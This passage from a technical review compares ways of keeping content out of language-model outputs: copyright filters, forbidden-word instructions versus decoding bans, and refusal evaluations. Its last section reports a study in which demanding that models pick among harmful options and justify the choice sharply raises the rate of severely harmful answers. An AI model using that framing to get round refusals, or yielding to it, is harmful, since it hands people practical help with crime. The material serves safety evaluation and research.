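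A method's win rate depends on which rivals are in the comparison, so it ranks methods within one table but does not measure how often any of them leaks. With the article in the prompt, MemFree had a win rate of 45.7 percent against the other kinds of protection. In a second comparison, on the same model and kind of article, the same version of MemFree had a win rate of 63.0 percent against the unprotected model and two versions of MemFree that block longer runs. The distributions that Wei and colleagues plot for each measure are more informative about leaks, and they show that the system prompt and MemFree both let some long copies through. All results come from greedy decoding, so they do not cover text that an unlearned model might produce only in a rare sample.

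For someone protecting a secret, a higher score on facts is a worse result. With the article in the prompt, the system prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 25.4 to 59.1 percent, while its score on blocklisted facts barely changed, at 54.3 compared with 53.9. This would be a very good result for a newspaper, but if a hospital put a patient's record in the prompt, the model would answer questions about the patient as well as it did without the system prompt.

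For the hospital, a low score on facts could also be a sign of general damage to the model. After gradient difference, the model's score fell to 16.9 on the blocklisted articles, but it also fell to 16.2 on the harmless items, which were articles that nobody had asked it to forget. The training therefore damaged the model's knowledge of news in general, so the low score on the blocklisted facts is weak evidence that the method removed those facts in particular.

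One of the benchmark's examples meets the requirement for copyright but not for secrecy. The article reports on an Amnesty International study of women who die in pregnancy and childbirth in Peru. Without protection, the model copied 139 consecutive words. With MemFree, the longest shared run fell to four words, but the output still said that poor, rural and indigenous women were dying for lack of adequate care, and it named Amnesty as the source. The score for similarity of meaning, which is 1 for identical content, fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. In another example, the model reproduced an article about the 2008 Atlantic hurricane season nearly word for word, but the filter corrupted the year to "200".

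Wei and colleagues also tested different lengths of blocked run while the article was in the prompt. Lengthening the run from 6 tokens to 24 lowered the win rate from 63.0 to 43.0 percent and raised the score on facts from 47.3 to 53.9, which equals the score without protection. Blocking shorter runs forces more changes, including to names and numbers, which have few synonyms. No length addressed near-duplicates or text with similar meaning.

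### Newer copyright filters

Later work confirms the weakness of blocking n-grams. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on ten books from Project Gutenberg and tried to remove the books one after another. They report that neither system prompts nor MemFree reduced the risk of infringement. They had an interest in the comparison because they were proposing an unlearning method, but their finding agrees with that of Wei and colleagues. *SCOPE* (2025) notes that paraphrases and minor edits can get past MemFree.

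He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do without a blocklist. They combine two models at every step. One, which they call risky, is a capable model trained on text of mixed origin, including copyrighted books. The other is a weaker "safe" model trained only on text in the public domain or under open licences. If the risky model gives the next token the probability r(v) and the safe model gives it s(v), the method chooses tokens in proportion to

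s(v)^w × r(v)^(1 − w),

where w lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the next word of a memorised novel has probability 0.99 in the risky model and 0.10 in the safe one, and that only one other word is possible. With w at 0.5, the memorised word has a probability of 77 percent, and with w at 0.75 it has 38 percent. Every word remains possible, so the method is gentler than a decoding constraint.

The method chooses w at each step to stay within a budget. It measures how far the combined probabilities q depart from the safe model's probabilities s by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all tokens v of q(v) × ln(q(v) / s(v)). The total over the whole text may not exceed a limit K. Steps where the two models agree use almost none of the budget, and the method saves the unused part for later steps where the risky model has more to contribute. If the risky model assigns the prompt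 a much higher probability than the safe model does, which suggests that it memorised the prompt, the budget starts in deficit and the output begins close to the safe model's.

This gives a mathematical guarantee that MemFree lacks, but only about an average. If the safe model would write a certain passage with probability s, limiting the divergence to K means the combined model writes it with probability at most about (K + 0.7) / ln(1/s). For a 100-token passage with s = e^(−200) and K = 50, the bound is about 25 percent, which is too high to reassure a publisher. He and colleagues also prove a version for a stricter measure, which limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each text. With the same numbers, the passage would have a probability of at most e^(−150), which is practically zero.

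He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on extracts from 16 novels under copyright. Their main measure is the share of the copying gap that the method closes, (m_r − m) / (m_r − m_s), where m is the amount of copying under the method and m_r and m_s are the amounts for the risky and safe models alone. If the risky model copied 100 words, the safe model 20 and the combination 40, the method would have closed 75 percent of the gap. They report that it closed up to 75 percent while fluency and factual accuracy stayed near their original level. Combining Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters took only 1.1 times as long as running the large model alone.

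The progress since CoTaEval is thus in speed and convenience. R-CAD took nearly twice as long as ordinary decoding, and MemFree and R-CAD both need a list of the protected works. He and colleagues say that two other recent methods that combine models need more preparation, because CP-Fuse needs models trained on separate portions of the data and TokenSwap needs a hand-picked list of words. All six measures behind the 75 percent compare wording, so the result doesn't show whether the output still retold the novel's plot. This leaves a partial gap for copyright, but secrecy depends entirely on whether the meaning is kept out. A safe model would also be a poor anchor for a secret that appears in openly licensed text, because it may itself have learned the secret.

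### Banning the label and keeping the judgement

It is hard to tell whether information has survived in a long text. The preliminary experiment with prohibited content by Nguyen and colleagues avoids this difficulty because the information is a choice between two values. Four Qwen models read IMDb film reviews and had to classify each as positive or negative. The prompt told them to return exactly one of those two words. In the first condition, they answered freely. In the second, the decoder allowed only "Positive" and "Negative". In the third, it banned both labels and allowed ten other words. "Good", "Favorable", "Impressive", "Satisfying" and "Enjoyable" counted as positive, and "Bad", "Critical", "Unfavorable", "Disappointing" and "Unsatisfactory" as negative. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

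| Condition | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 81.6 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 94.6 |
| Only the two labels | 81.6 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 94.8 |
| Only the ten other words | 76.0 | 83.4 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

Banning the labels lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points compared with free answers. A model that picked one of the ten words at random would be right half the time, so each model kept about four fifths of its advantage over chance. In the middle condition, restricting the models to a list that contained their preferred words had almost no effect, so the loss comes from the change of vocabulary or from the longer list.

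Nguyen and colleagues consider the result promising for content filtering, since the models can give the intended answer without the prohibited words. That is true for a publisher who only needs to avoid a list of terms. But if the aim was to keep the verdict on the film from the reader, the ban failed in most cases, and the same percentages measure how often the verdict got through.

The experiment has limits as a test of how models behave under a ban. The ten words all express a verdict, so the models could not decline or answer neutrally, and the list of allowed words steered them toward a substitute. A ban on only "Positive" and "Negative" would leave the rest of the vocabulary open and might produce fewer leaks. The prompt also called for the labels that the decoder banned, and such conflicts can lower accuracy by themselves. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the choice of words,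 since "Critical" can describe a review that isn't hostile and a model may rarely use "Unsatisfactory" of a film. Finally, the score compares each answer with the true verdict. Testing whether a model's own judgement survived would require measuring how often its answer under the ban matches its free answer to the same review, even when the free answer is wrong.

### Scoring each standard

To check for exact wording, a tester can measure the longest run of words that the output shares with the withheld text. Wei and colleagues first lowercase everything and remove punctuation, so that a stray comma doesn't break up a match. The score still misses a copy with a misspelling every few words, and it wrongly flags common phrases. Ippolito and colleagues ran their filter on the reference answers of standard benchmarks and found that 89 percent of the summaries of US bills contained at least one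 10-gram on the filter's list. These 10-grams included the titles of laws, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974.

Some of the matches were false positives from the Bloom filter. In summaries of scientific papers, 1.4 percent of the 10-grams matched, close to the filter's false-positive rate of 1 percent, yet 87 percent of the summaries contained a match. If each 10-gram has a 1 percent chance of a false positive, a text containing 200 such sequences has an 87 percent chance of at least one. Long outputs therefore need an exact check after the Bloom filter.

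Scores for close paraphrase tolerate small changes to different degrees. MinHash, one of the measures in CoTaEval, estimates what share of all the three-word sequences in two texts appears in both. If someone changes one word in the middle of a ten-word sentence, three of its eight sequences change, and the similarity falls from 1 to 5/11, or 0.45. The same change barely affects edit distance if the new word is short. A cut-off that suits one measure therefore can't be reused for another, and a tester has to set each one by reading examples on both sides of it, as Ippolito and colleagues did for BLEU. None of these scores reflects what the changed word means, so the invented sentence about the Leeds factory opening would count as a near-copy of the memo, and the true account of "no plant in Leeds" would count as harmless.

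To compare meaning, Wei and colleagues use a small model to convert each text into a list of 384 numbers, then compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Texts on the same subject get similar lists, so this score detects paraphrases that word counts miss. But it measures similarity of subject more than agreement on facts, so an article denying that the factory closed would probably score high too. This makes the 0.90 in the Peru example hard to interpret without knowing what an independent article on maternal deaths in Peru would score.

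Questions come closer to the information standard, because each one targets a fact. In CoTaEval the model answers them, which tests what it can still say when asked. To test what a particular output gives away, a tester can put the same questions to two readers, human or machine, who have not seen the withheld text, and show the output to only one of them. The difference between their scores measures the leak, since the score of the reader without the output reflects how much could have been guessed. The choice of reader can distort the result in either direction. An expert may deduce a fact from a hint that would mean nothing to most people, and a careless reader may overlook a fact stated plainly.

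Scoring the answers also introduces errors. CoTaEval uses F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that are correct and the share of the correct words that the answer contains. If the correct answer is "3 March", the wrong answer "4 March" scores 0.5, while the correct answer "the third of March" scores only 0.33. For short secrets such as names, dates and quantities, a tester should instead list the acceptable forms of each fact in advance and mark every answer as right or wrong.

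## Being told not to say a word and being prevented from saying it

A model told not to write "Paris" can still write it, but a decoding constraint prevents it from doing so, sometimes without any mention of a rule in the prompt. A comparison of the two therefore has to separate what the prompt contained from what the model could write.

### Why instructions fail

An instruction works against the model's existing inclination to write the word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, calls the strength of this inclination semantic pressure. It is the probability that the model answers with the word when nothing in the prompt forbids it:

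P₀ = the sum over all spellings s of p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × e(s).

Here x is the prompt, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens of one spelling. The spellings are the word's different capitalisations, each with and without a leading space. The factor e(s) is the probability that the token after the spelling does not start with a letter or digit, which stops "Parisian" from counting as "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.70 and " Paris" 0.20, and e(s) were 0.95 for both, the pressure would be 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

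Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious one-word answer. They include idioms with the last word missing ("A bird in the hand is worth two in the ..."), facts, everyday knowledge and invented scenes. Rana instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, not to use the obvious word, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt, for a total of 40,000.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word (%) |
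|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9 |

In the last group, the model would give the word at least 80 percent of the time if nothing forbade it, and the instruction roughly halves that rate. But this group accounts for about 70 percent of all violations. Pressure predicts the average violation rate better than it predicts single cases. The violation rate hardly changes between pressures of 0.4 and 0.8, and Rana notes that individual prompts vary widely around the fitted curve.

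The task is also unusually hard to comply with, because a one-word answer leaves fewer good alternatives than a longer text does. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B respond to 136 prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment". The responses named the concept of interest (a white bear, for this prompt) in 10 percent of cases when the prompt did not mention it, in 12 percent when the prompt forbade something unrelated, such as flowers, and in none when the prompt forbade the concept itself. However, Ramnauth and Scassellati say that they excluded outputs with the forbidden word from their analyses of this last condition. If they did so before counting, the rate would be zero regardless of what the model wrote.

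They also measured how close each description was in meaning to the forbidden concept. Descriptions written under the ban were slightly closer, by 0.012 on their similarity score, than descriptions from prompts that never mentioned the concept. When the prompt ruled out self-harm, for example, the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

### Whether naming the word makes it more likely

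Instructions not to say a word may fail because of priming, in which mentioning the word makes it more likely. Rana tests this by comparing P₁, the word's probability with the instruction in the prompt, with P₀. On greedy answers, the model broke the rule for 624 prompts and complied for 1,876. P₁ was higher than P₀ in 170 of the failures (27.2 percent) and about 240 of the successes (12.8 percent), so the model complied more often than not even when the instruction had made the word more likely.

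In another 39.9 percent of failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but the word was still the most likely output. In the remaining 32.9 percent, the instruction had little effect. By this measure, priming accounts for a minority of failures. The first version of the paper attributed 87.5 percent of failures to priming, largely because the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not". The corrected version also checks the successes and finds the same attention pattern in 92.6 percent of them, compared with 89.6 percent of failures.

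Even the 27.2 percent figure depends partly on how priming is defined. A word with a probability of 2 percent can become the greedy answer only if its probability rises, so a failure at very low pressure almost has to count as priming. Rana also did not test instructions that don't name the word, such as "do not mention any cities", so the rise in probability could come from something in the instruction other than the word itself.

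Rana then looked for where in the model successes and failures diverge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers that update the activations in turn. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. For prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the last layer's feed-forward network added 12.4 points to the word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while its attention subtracted 0.8 points in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the instruction, the two groups barely differed.

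To test for a causal role, Rana took the activations from a run without the instruction and inserted them into a run with it, one layer at a time, at the position just before the answer. This changed nothing in layers 0 to 17. In successes, it raised the word's probability by 24 and 38 points at the last two layers, which undid the suppression. In failures, it lowered the probability there by up to 15 points, which suggests the instruction had pushed the model towards the word.

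The result supports a role for the late layers, but the effect sizes need careful interpretation. Inserting activations after the last layer restores the answer the model gives without the instruction, so the 38 points just measure the instruction's effect. The experiment also drew its 250 prompts equally from the five pressure groups. Failures at low pressure, where the instruction typically raises the word's probability, therefore had far more weight than they do among the full 2,500 prompts.

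Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, make a stronger claim for priming. The title refers to a psychological experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. They tested nine openly available models on 5,000 templated prompts. Each prompt contained a topic, then an instruction not to mention a certain word, then up to 1,024 tokens of filler, which was related text, grammatical text with little content, or repetition of the surrounding text. They then measured the forbidden word's probability without having the model generate text.

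Mann and colleagues report a rebound in most of the models, strongest after related text and weakest after repetition. But they define rebound as a higher probability than after the longest 5 percent of fillers, because they assume the instruction has worn off by then. A word mentioned a moment ago is often more likely than one mentioned a thousand tokens earlier, whether or not the earlier text forbade it, so their measure can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of recent mention. Comparing against a prompt with no instruction, as Rana does with P₁ and P₀, would be more direct. Mann and colleagues define such a score, but their main results use the long-filler baseline.

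The abstract of *Don't Think of the White Bear* also says that rebound intensifies with longer filler. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's measure of rebound, which by definition averages zero at the longest lengths. In the paper's results, rebound falls to half its peak within the shortest quarter of fillers for 26 of the 27 combinations of model and filler. The abstract of a later version omits the claim about length.

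Mann and colleagues agree with Rana that some parts of a model push a forbidden word down while others push it up. When they disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one by one, they found that 29.7 percent suppressed the word and 26.7 percent promoted it. They find the strongest promoters in layers 12 to 17 of 32, whereas Rana places the difference in the last third of the model and finds that no single layer's attention output shifts the probability by more than 10 points. The two studies differ on how general the effect is. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the nine models, showed little or no rebound, and in Rana's data the instruction raised the word's probability for only about one prompt in six.

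*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a literal string matters, though in a different task. It studies models that operate software by writing commands and sometimes repeat a command that has just failed. Telling the models not to repeat failed commands had no measurable effect on the log-probability of repetition (a change of +0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to +0.21). Replacing the failed command in the transcript with a description of the failure lowered the log-probability by 13.22, which makes repetition roughly half a million times less likely. But those commands were likely because of the transcript, whereas "Paris" is likely because of the question and what the model learned in training, and it would remain likely if the instruction said "the capital" instead.

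### Static and backtracking bans

An enforced ban doesn't depend on any of this, but how it is built affects the rest of the text. A static ban masks the same tokens at every step. A backtracking ban checks the text as the model writes it, and when a forbidden word or phrase appears, it goes back to where that word or phrase began and chooses a different token there.

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared a static ban with a backtracking ban as ways to remove overused phrases from fiction. A static ban has to block the first token of an expression, so it also blocks unrelated words that begin with the same token, and it does more damage as the list grows. With 8,000 banned patterns, stories by gemma-3-12b, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, scored 28 out of 100 for writing quality under a static ban and contained repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages.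 The backtracking ban removed every listed pattern, and quality was slightly higher than without any ban. Another language model, GPT-5, did the scoring, and Paech and colleagues were evaluating their own tool, but the difference in quality between the two bans is very large.

Backtracking made writing 69 to 96 percent slower, depending on the length of the list. Paech and colleagues designed their tool so that, at less than full strength, it lets a banned word through when the alternatives are much less probable. A model can then still write an essay about tapestries even when "tapestry" is banned. In a banned-output test, such an exception would look like a failure of the model, so testers need to run the tool at full strength.

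### Taboo under different restrictions

Candussio and colleagues compared instructions, both kinds of ban and steering on the same task. They used 194 cards from an Italian version of Taboo. Each card has a target word to describe and a list of forbidden words. The models were Google's gemma-3-4b-it, with 4 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with and without a written chain of reasoning before the answer. Each model wrote one description of up to 30 words per card, using greedy decoding.

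The unrestricted prompt asked for a description that would let someone guess the target. The prompted condition added a list of forbidden words and told the model not to use them or any word with the same root. The static ban masked tokens that shared their beginning with the stem of a forbidden word. The backtracking ban checked each completed word and went back if its stem was on the list. Steering, which pushed activations away from the forbidden words, acted on layer 29 of 34 and was tested only on Gemma.

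A description counted as compliant if it contained no forbidden word, no word sharing a root with one, and no mention of the target. The results below are percentages of cards.

| Condition | Gemma, compliant | Gemma, names target | gpt-oss without reasoning, compliant | gpt-oss without reasoning, names target | gpt-oss with reasoning, compliant | gpt-oss with reasoning, names target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
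| No restriction | 34.0 | 1.5 | 24.7 | 12.9 | 34.0 | 4.1 |
| Instruction | 91.2 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 3.1 | 97.4 | 2.1 |
| Static ban | 98.5 | 1.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 92.3 | 7.7 |
| Backtracking ban | 96.4 | 3.6 | 82.0 | 17.5 | 87.1 | 12.4 |
| Steering | 55.7 | 1.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The instruction worked much better for Gemma than Rana's high-pressure results might suggest. It reduced the share of descriptions with a forbidden word, or a relative of one, from 64 to 7 percent. A 30-word description, unlike a one-word answer, leaves room to express the idea without the forbidden word.

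Steering was the least reliable restriction. Nearly a third of the steered descriptions still contained a forbidden word exactly as listed, and another 12 percent contained a related word. Steering evidently disturbed the choice of language too. In the sample that human readers saw, 45 percent of steered descriptions switched out of Italian, mostly into English, French or Spanish, compared with 6 percent under the bans and none under the instruction. Under a ban, switching languages can also preserve the forbidden meaning, because a list of Italian stems doesn't cover an English translation.

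The bans eliminated almost all forbidden words. Candussio and colleagues write that the backtracking ban recorded no violations. This is true of Gemma, but their results for gpt-oss with reasoning show forbidden words on two cards and a related word on one, so the later scoring must have detected something that the check during writing did not.

The static ban blocked far more tokens than necessary. The card for the exclamation "accipicchia" forbids the phrase "per la miseria". The software treated "per" and "la", the Italian for "for" and "the", as forbidden stems and masked 2,171 tokens, many of them unrelated words that begin the same way. On average, it masked 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of 262,145. At that scale the excess did little visible harm, and Gemma's compliance was slightly higher than under the backtracking ban. The collapse that Paech and colleagues observed occurred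 when thousands of patterns were banned at once.

The bans did not cover the target word, and most of the remaining failures under the bans came from naming it. Without reasoning, gpt-oss named the target on 6 of the 194 cards under the instruction, 25 with no restriction and 34 under each ban. The difference between 6 and 34 is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between 25 and 34 could easily be. With reasoning, the model named the target on 8 cards with no restriction and 24 under the backtracking ban, a difference that is also unlikely to be chance. A plausible explanation is that the mask shifts probability from the banned clue words to the target, which appears in the prompt.

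With reasoning, the instruction was more effective than either ban, and compliance rose from 72.2 to 97.4 percent. Part of this improvement may come from a repetition penalty that Candussio and colleagues applied when the model reasoned. The penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already occurred. In some software it also covers the prompt, which in this condition contained the forbidden words.

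### Which prompt accompanied the bans

What these comparisons show depends on whether the prompt also listed the forbidden words when a ban was in place. Candussio and colleagues describe only two prompts, one with the list and one without, and assign the one with the list to the prompted condition. This suggests that the bans and the steering used the prompt without the list.

The results for gpt-oss support this reading. Adding the list and the instruction cut the share of descriptions that name the target from 12.9 to 3.1 percent, perhaps because a list of forbidden words makes the task recognisable as Taboo, where naming the target is the most obvious mistake. If the prompts under the bans had contained the same text, the share there would probably have been similarly low, but it was 17.5 percent.

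On this reading, comparing a ban with no restriction isolates the effect of enforcement, because only the ban differs. A ban and the instruction differ in both enforcement and prompt, so the finding that gpt-oss names the target more often under bans than under instructions mostly reflects the difference in prompts.

### Whether bans produce better descriptions

Candussio and colleagues conclude that prompting makes descriptions less informative, while enforced bans lead a model to paraphrase more precisely. As evidence, they report that human readers guessed the target from 38.1 percent of the descriptions written under a ban, 31.0 percent of the steered ones and 23.4 percent of the prompted ones.

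The samples behind these figures are small. The percentages fit 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64, which together give the reported overall rate of 30.77 percent. If the guesses were independent, the 95 percent interval for the advantage of bans over prompting runs from slightly below zero to about 30 points. That match with the overall rate also implies that the human test included no descriptions written without a restriction, so it can't show whether a ban improved the descriptions.

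Language models also guessed the targets, and their results do cover the unrestricted descriptions. The table gives the percentage of cards for which the target was among the guessing model's top ten guesses.

| Condition | Gemma describes, gpt-oss guesses | Gemma describes, Gemma guesses | gpt-oss without reasoning describes, gpt-oss guesses | gpt-oss without reasoning describes, Gemma guesses | gpt-oss with reasoning describes, gpt-oss guesses | gpt-oss with reasoning describes, Gemma guesses |
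|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 9.3 | 24.7 | 6.2 | 17.5 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Instruction | 3.6 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 18.6 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Static ban | 7.7 | 17.5 | 2.1 | 24.2 | 5.7 | 19.6 |
| Backtracking ban | 8.8 | 17.0 | 2.1 | 24.7 | 4.6 | 20.6 |
| Steering | 5.7 | 21.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Descriptions written under a ban beat the prompted ones in five of the six columns, as Candussio and colleagues say. But unrestricted descriptions did better than those written under a ban in five of the six. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the unrestricted descriptions use forbidden words, which are on the cards because they are the best clues. Steered descriptions also benefit from the forbidden words they still contain. The pattern fits a simpler explanation, that a description loses some of its clues under a ban and more under an instruction.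 When the prompt lists the forbidden words, a model may avoid the whole subject around them, whereas a model under a silent ban starts to describe the target normally and departs from that only where the ban takes effect.

Bans outperform the unrestricted condition in only one column, gpt-oss without reasoning, with Gemma guessing. Gemma had the target in its top ten on 11 or 12 more cards under the bans than under the instruction. But the descriptions also named the target outright on 28 more cards, which is enough to explain the gain without better paraphrasing.

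The guessing models are also poor stand-ins for people. Neither ranked the target word first for any description that gpt-oss wrote without reasoning, although 34 of the descriptions under each ban contained the word. This suggests that either the models avoid repeating a word they have just read or the scoring is faulty. Human players guessed the target from 95 percent of other people's spoken descriptions and 85 percent of their written ones, but Gemma's first guess was wrong for all of them. The human results match the ranking only when gpt-oss guesses, although Candussio and colleagues say they mirror the ranking by the model guessers. Gemma did better on the steered descriptions than on those written under a ban.

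Individual descriptions don't show a clear gain in precision either. Under a ban, Gemma described "semolino" (semolina) as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. With reasoning, gpt-oss described "falegname" (carpenter) as the art of transforming wood, which points a guesser to the craft rather than the person. Candussio and colleagues checked 160 descriptions and judged 25 inappropriate for the target.

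A fourth condition that lists the words in the prompt and also blocks them during decoding would separate the two explanations. If the list makes descriptions vague, the descriptions in this condition should be about as hard to guess from as those written with the list alone. If enforcement leads to more precise wording, they should be easier to guess from. The target word would also have to be blocked, so that no description could succeed by naming it.

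## Refusing a request and avoiding the content when refusal is unavailable

Developers don't train models to refuse Taboo cards, so a comparison of instructions and bans in that game can ignore refusals. Refusals matter for requests that developers train models to refuse, such as those for help with fraud. A high refusal rate on these requests doesn't show what a model would write if it couldn't refuse.

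### How testers score refusals

In a refusal evaluation, the tester gives the model requests it ought to decline, lets it answer freely and classifies each answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 13 openly available chat models and 100 harmful requests. They used greedy decoding and allowed answers of up to 512 tokens. For their refusal score, they counted an answer as a refusal if it contained at least one phrase from a list of common refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI".

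Phrase matching takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same answer. But Arditi and colleagues point out that it only recognises stock refusals and does not check whether an answer is coherent or harmful. They therefore add a safety score, which uses Llama Guard 2, a model Meta trained to detect harmful content, to label each answer safe or unsafe.

A model can do well on either of the two scores and poorly on the other. Suppose a company has told its chatbot to keep the closure of the Leeds factory secret, and an employee asks whether any factories will close.

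| Answer | Contains a refusal phrase | Conveys the withheld content |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't discuss that." | yes | no |
| "I'm sorry to say that the Leeds factory will close on 3 March." | yes | yes |
| "The annual report describes the company's plans." | no | no |
| "The Leeds factory will close on 3 March." | no | yes |

Phrase matching treats the first two answers alike, although the second reveals the secret. It also counts the third answer as a failure to refuse, although that answer doesn't reveal the secret. Replacing the phrase list with a language model as judge would correct the score for the second answer, since a judge can tell an apology from a refusal. The judge would still count the third answer as a failure to refuse, because it is not a refusal.

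A simple equation connects the two scores. If R is the share of requests that the model refuses, the share of answers that leak is

H = R × (leak rate among refusals) + (1 − R) × (leak rate among other answers).

If a model refuses 90 percent of requests (R = 0.9) and no refusal leaks the withheld content, at most 10 percent of its outputs contain that content (H ≤ 0.1). When decoding constraints exclude refusal, R falls to zero, and H depends almost entirely on how the model handles the 90 percent of requests it would normally refuse. Its unconstrained answers contain no information about how it would handle those requests.

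### Running the same requests twice

To get the missing information, the tester uses a paired design, running each request once without constraints and once with refusal excluded, then cross-tabulating the results. The table shows invented numbers for 200 requests.

| | Avoids the content when refusal is excluded | Leaks when refusal is excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses when free | 162 | 18 | 180 |
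| Answers when free | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

This model refuses 180 requests, or 90 percent. When it can't refuse, it leaks the content in 18 of those 180 cases, or 10 percent. A second model might also refuse 180 requests but leak the content in 153 of them, or 85 percent, when it can't refuse.

The tester needs the individual pairs as well as the totals. If the table showed only that the model refused 180 requests and leaked on 30, anywhere from 10 to 30 of the leaks could be on requests it had refused.

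The second run must also leave the model some way to avoid the content. If every output the decoder allows conveys the withheld content, the model will always leak it, regardless of its training. A multiple-choice version therefore needs at least one harmless option. With one harmful option among four, a model that picks at random leaks in 25 percent of cases, so only a rate clearly below that is evidence of avoidance. Asking harmless questions in the same format shows how much of the change comes from the format.

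### Questions with only harmful options

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, compare free and forced answers to the same requests, although their forced condition differs from the one described above. They wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, each with four answer options, all harmful. The questions are divided equally among five subjects: public disorder, deception of institutions, violence, property crime and invasion of privacy. Translators and native speakers produced matching English versions. The study covers 14 models, counting Qwen3-8B twice, with and without written reasoning.

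Each question appeared in seven formats. The first was the open question alone. The second added the options, the third asked for a choice, and the fourth asked for one more explicitly. The fifth also asked for reasons, and the last two asked for further detail. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified whether each answer was severely harmful, meaning it went beyond choosing an option and gave concrete harmful reasoning or practical detail. The table gives the average percentage of such answers. The figures for the second, third, fourth and sixth formats were calculated from the counts that Chen and colleagues list by subject.

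| Language | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.7 | 8.0 | 20.7 | 35.4 | 53.4 | 33.4 | 31.6 |
| English | 5.0 | 10.0 | 23.7 | 33.4 | 51.7 | 47.6 | 44.1 |

Adding the options without asking for a choice raised the average by only 3 to 5 points. Most of the increase came from explicitly demanding a choice and then reasons.

The averages conceal very large differences between models. These are the percentages of severely harmful answers for eight of them.

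| Model | Chinese, format 1 | Chinese, format 5 | Chinese, format 7 | English, format 1 | English, format 5 | English, format 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 30.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 | 32.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.0 | 61.0 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 62.0 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 68.7 | 50.0 | 0.7 | 91.7 | 91.0 |
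| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3 | 70.3 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 64.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 0.3 | 89.3 | 80.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 91.3 | 82.7 | 42.3 | 76.0 | 85.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-4B gave no severely harmful answers to the 300 open questions in Chinese. In the fifth format, their rates of severely harmful answers were 5, 61, 69 and 90 percent, respectively. On the open questions alone, the four models would have appeared equally safe. Mistral-7B often gave harmful answers even when it was free to refuse, and it alone accounts for more than half of the average for the open questions in both languages. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not apply to current systems.

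The drop after the fifth format also varies by model and language. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70.3 to 6.0 percent in Chinese as soon as the prompt asked for more detail, but only from 64.0 to 38.7 percent in English, and DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly changed in English. The drop may occur because asking for practical detail makes a question's harmful purpose easier to recognise. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and they note that their formats change several things at once.

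The drop shows that the models could still refuse. The restriction was only in the prompt's wording, and the decoder would have allowed a refusal at any point. The study therefore measures how much asking for a choice reduces refusals. It can't show what the models would have written if refusal had been impossible, and forcing a choice among these options would have made every answer harmful.

### The role of the options

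Several smaller experiments separate the effect of the options from that of the rest of the prompt. They use either the severe score or a broader one, which counts any answer that favours or justifies a harmful option. On the Chinese questions in the fifth format, GPT-4o's broader score was 31.0 percent. Removing the options but keeping the request for an explanation lowered it to 8.7 percent, while removing the request but keeping the options lowered it only to 30.0 percent.

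Chen and colleagues also kept the harmful questions but replaced the four options with harmless, plausible ones. The rate of severely harmful answers in the four models they tested fell from 27–71 percent to 0–2 percent. The models still chose an option in most cases, so willingness to answer multiple-choice questions doesn't by itself lead to harmful content. The rates with harmful options were 3 to 12 percentage points lower than in the main results for the same models, languages and format, so differences of that size between conditions are weak evidence. The drop after replacing the options was far larger.

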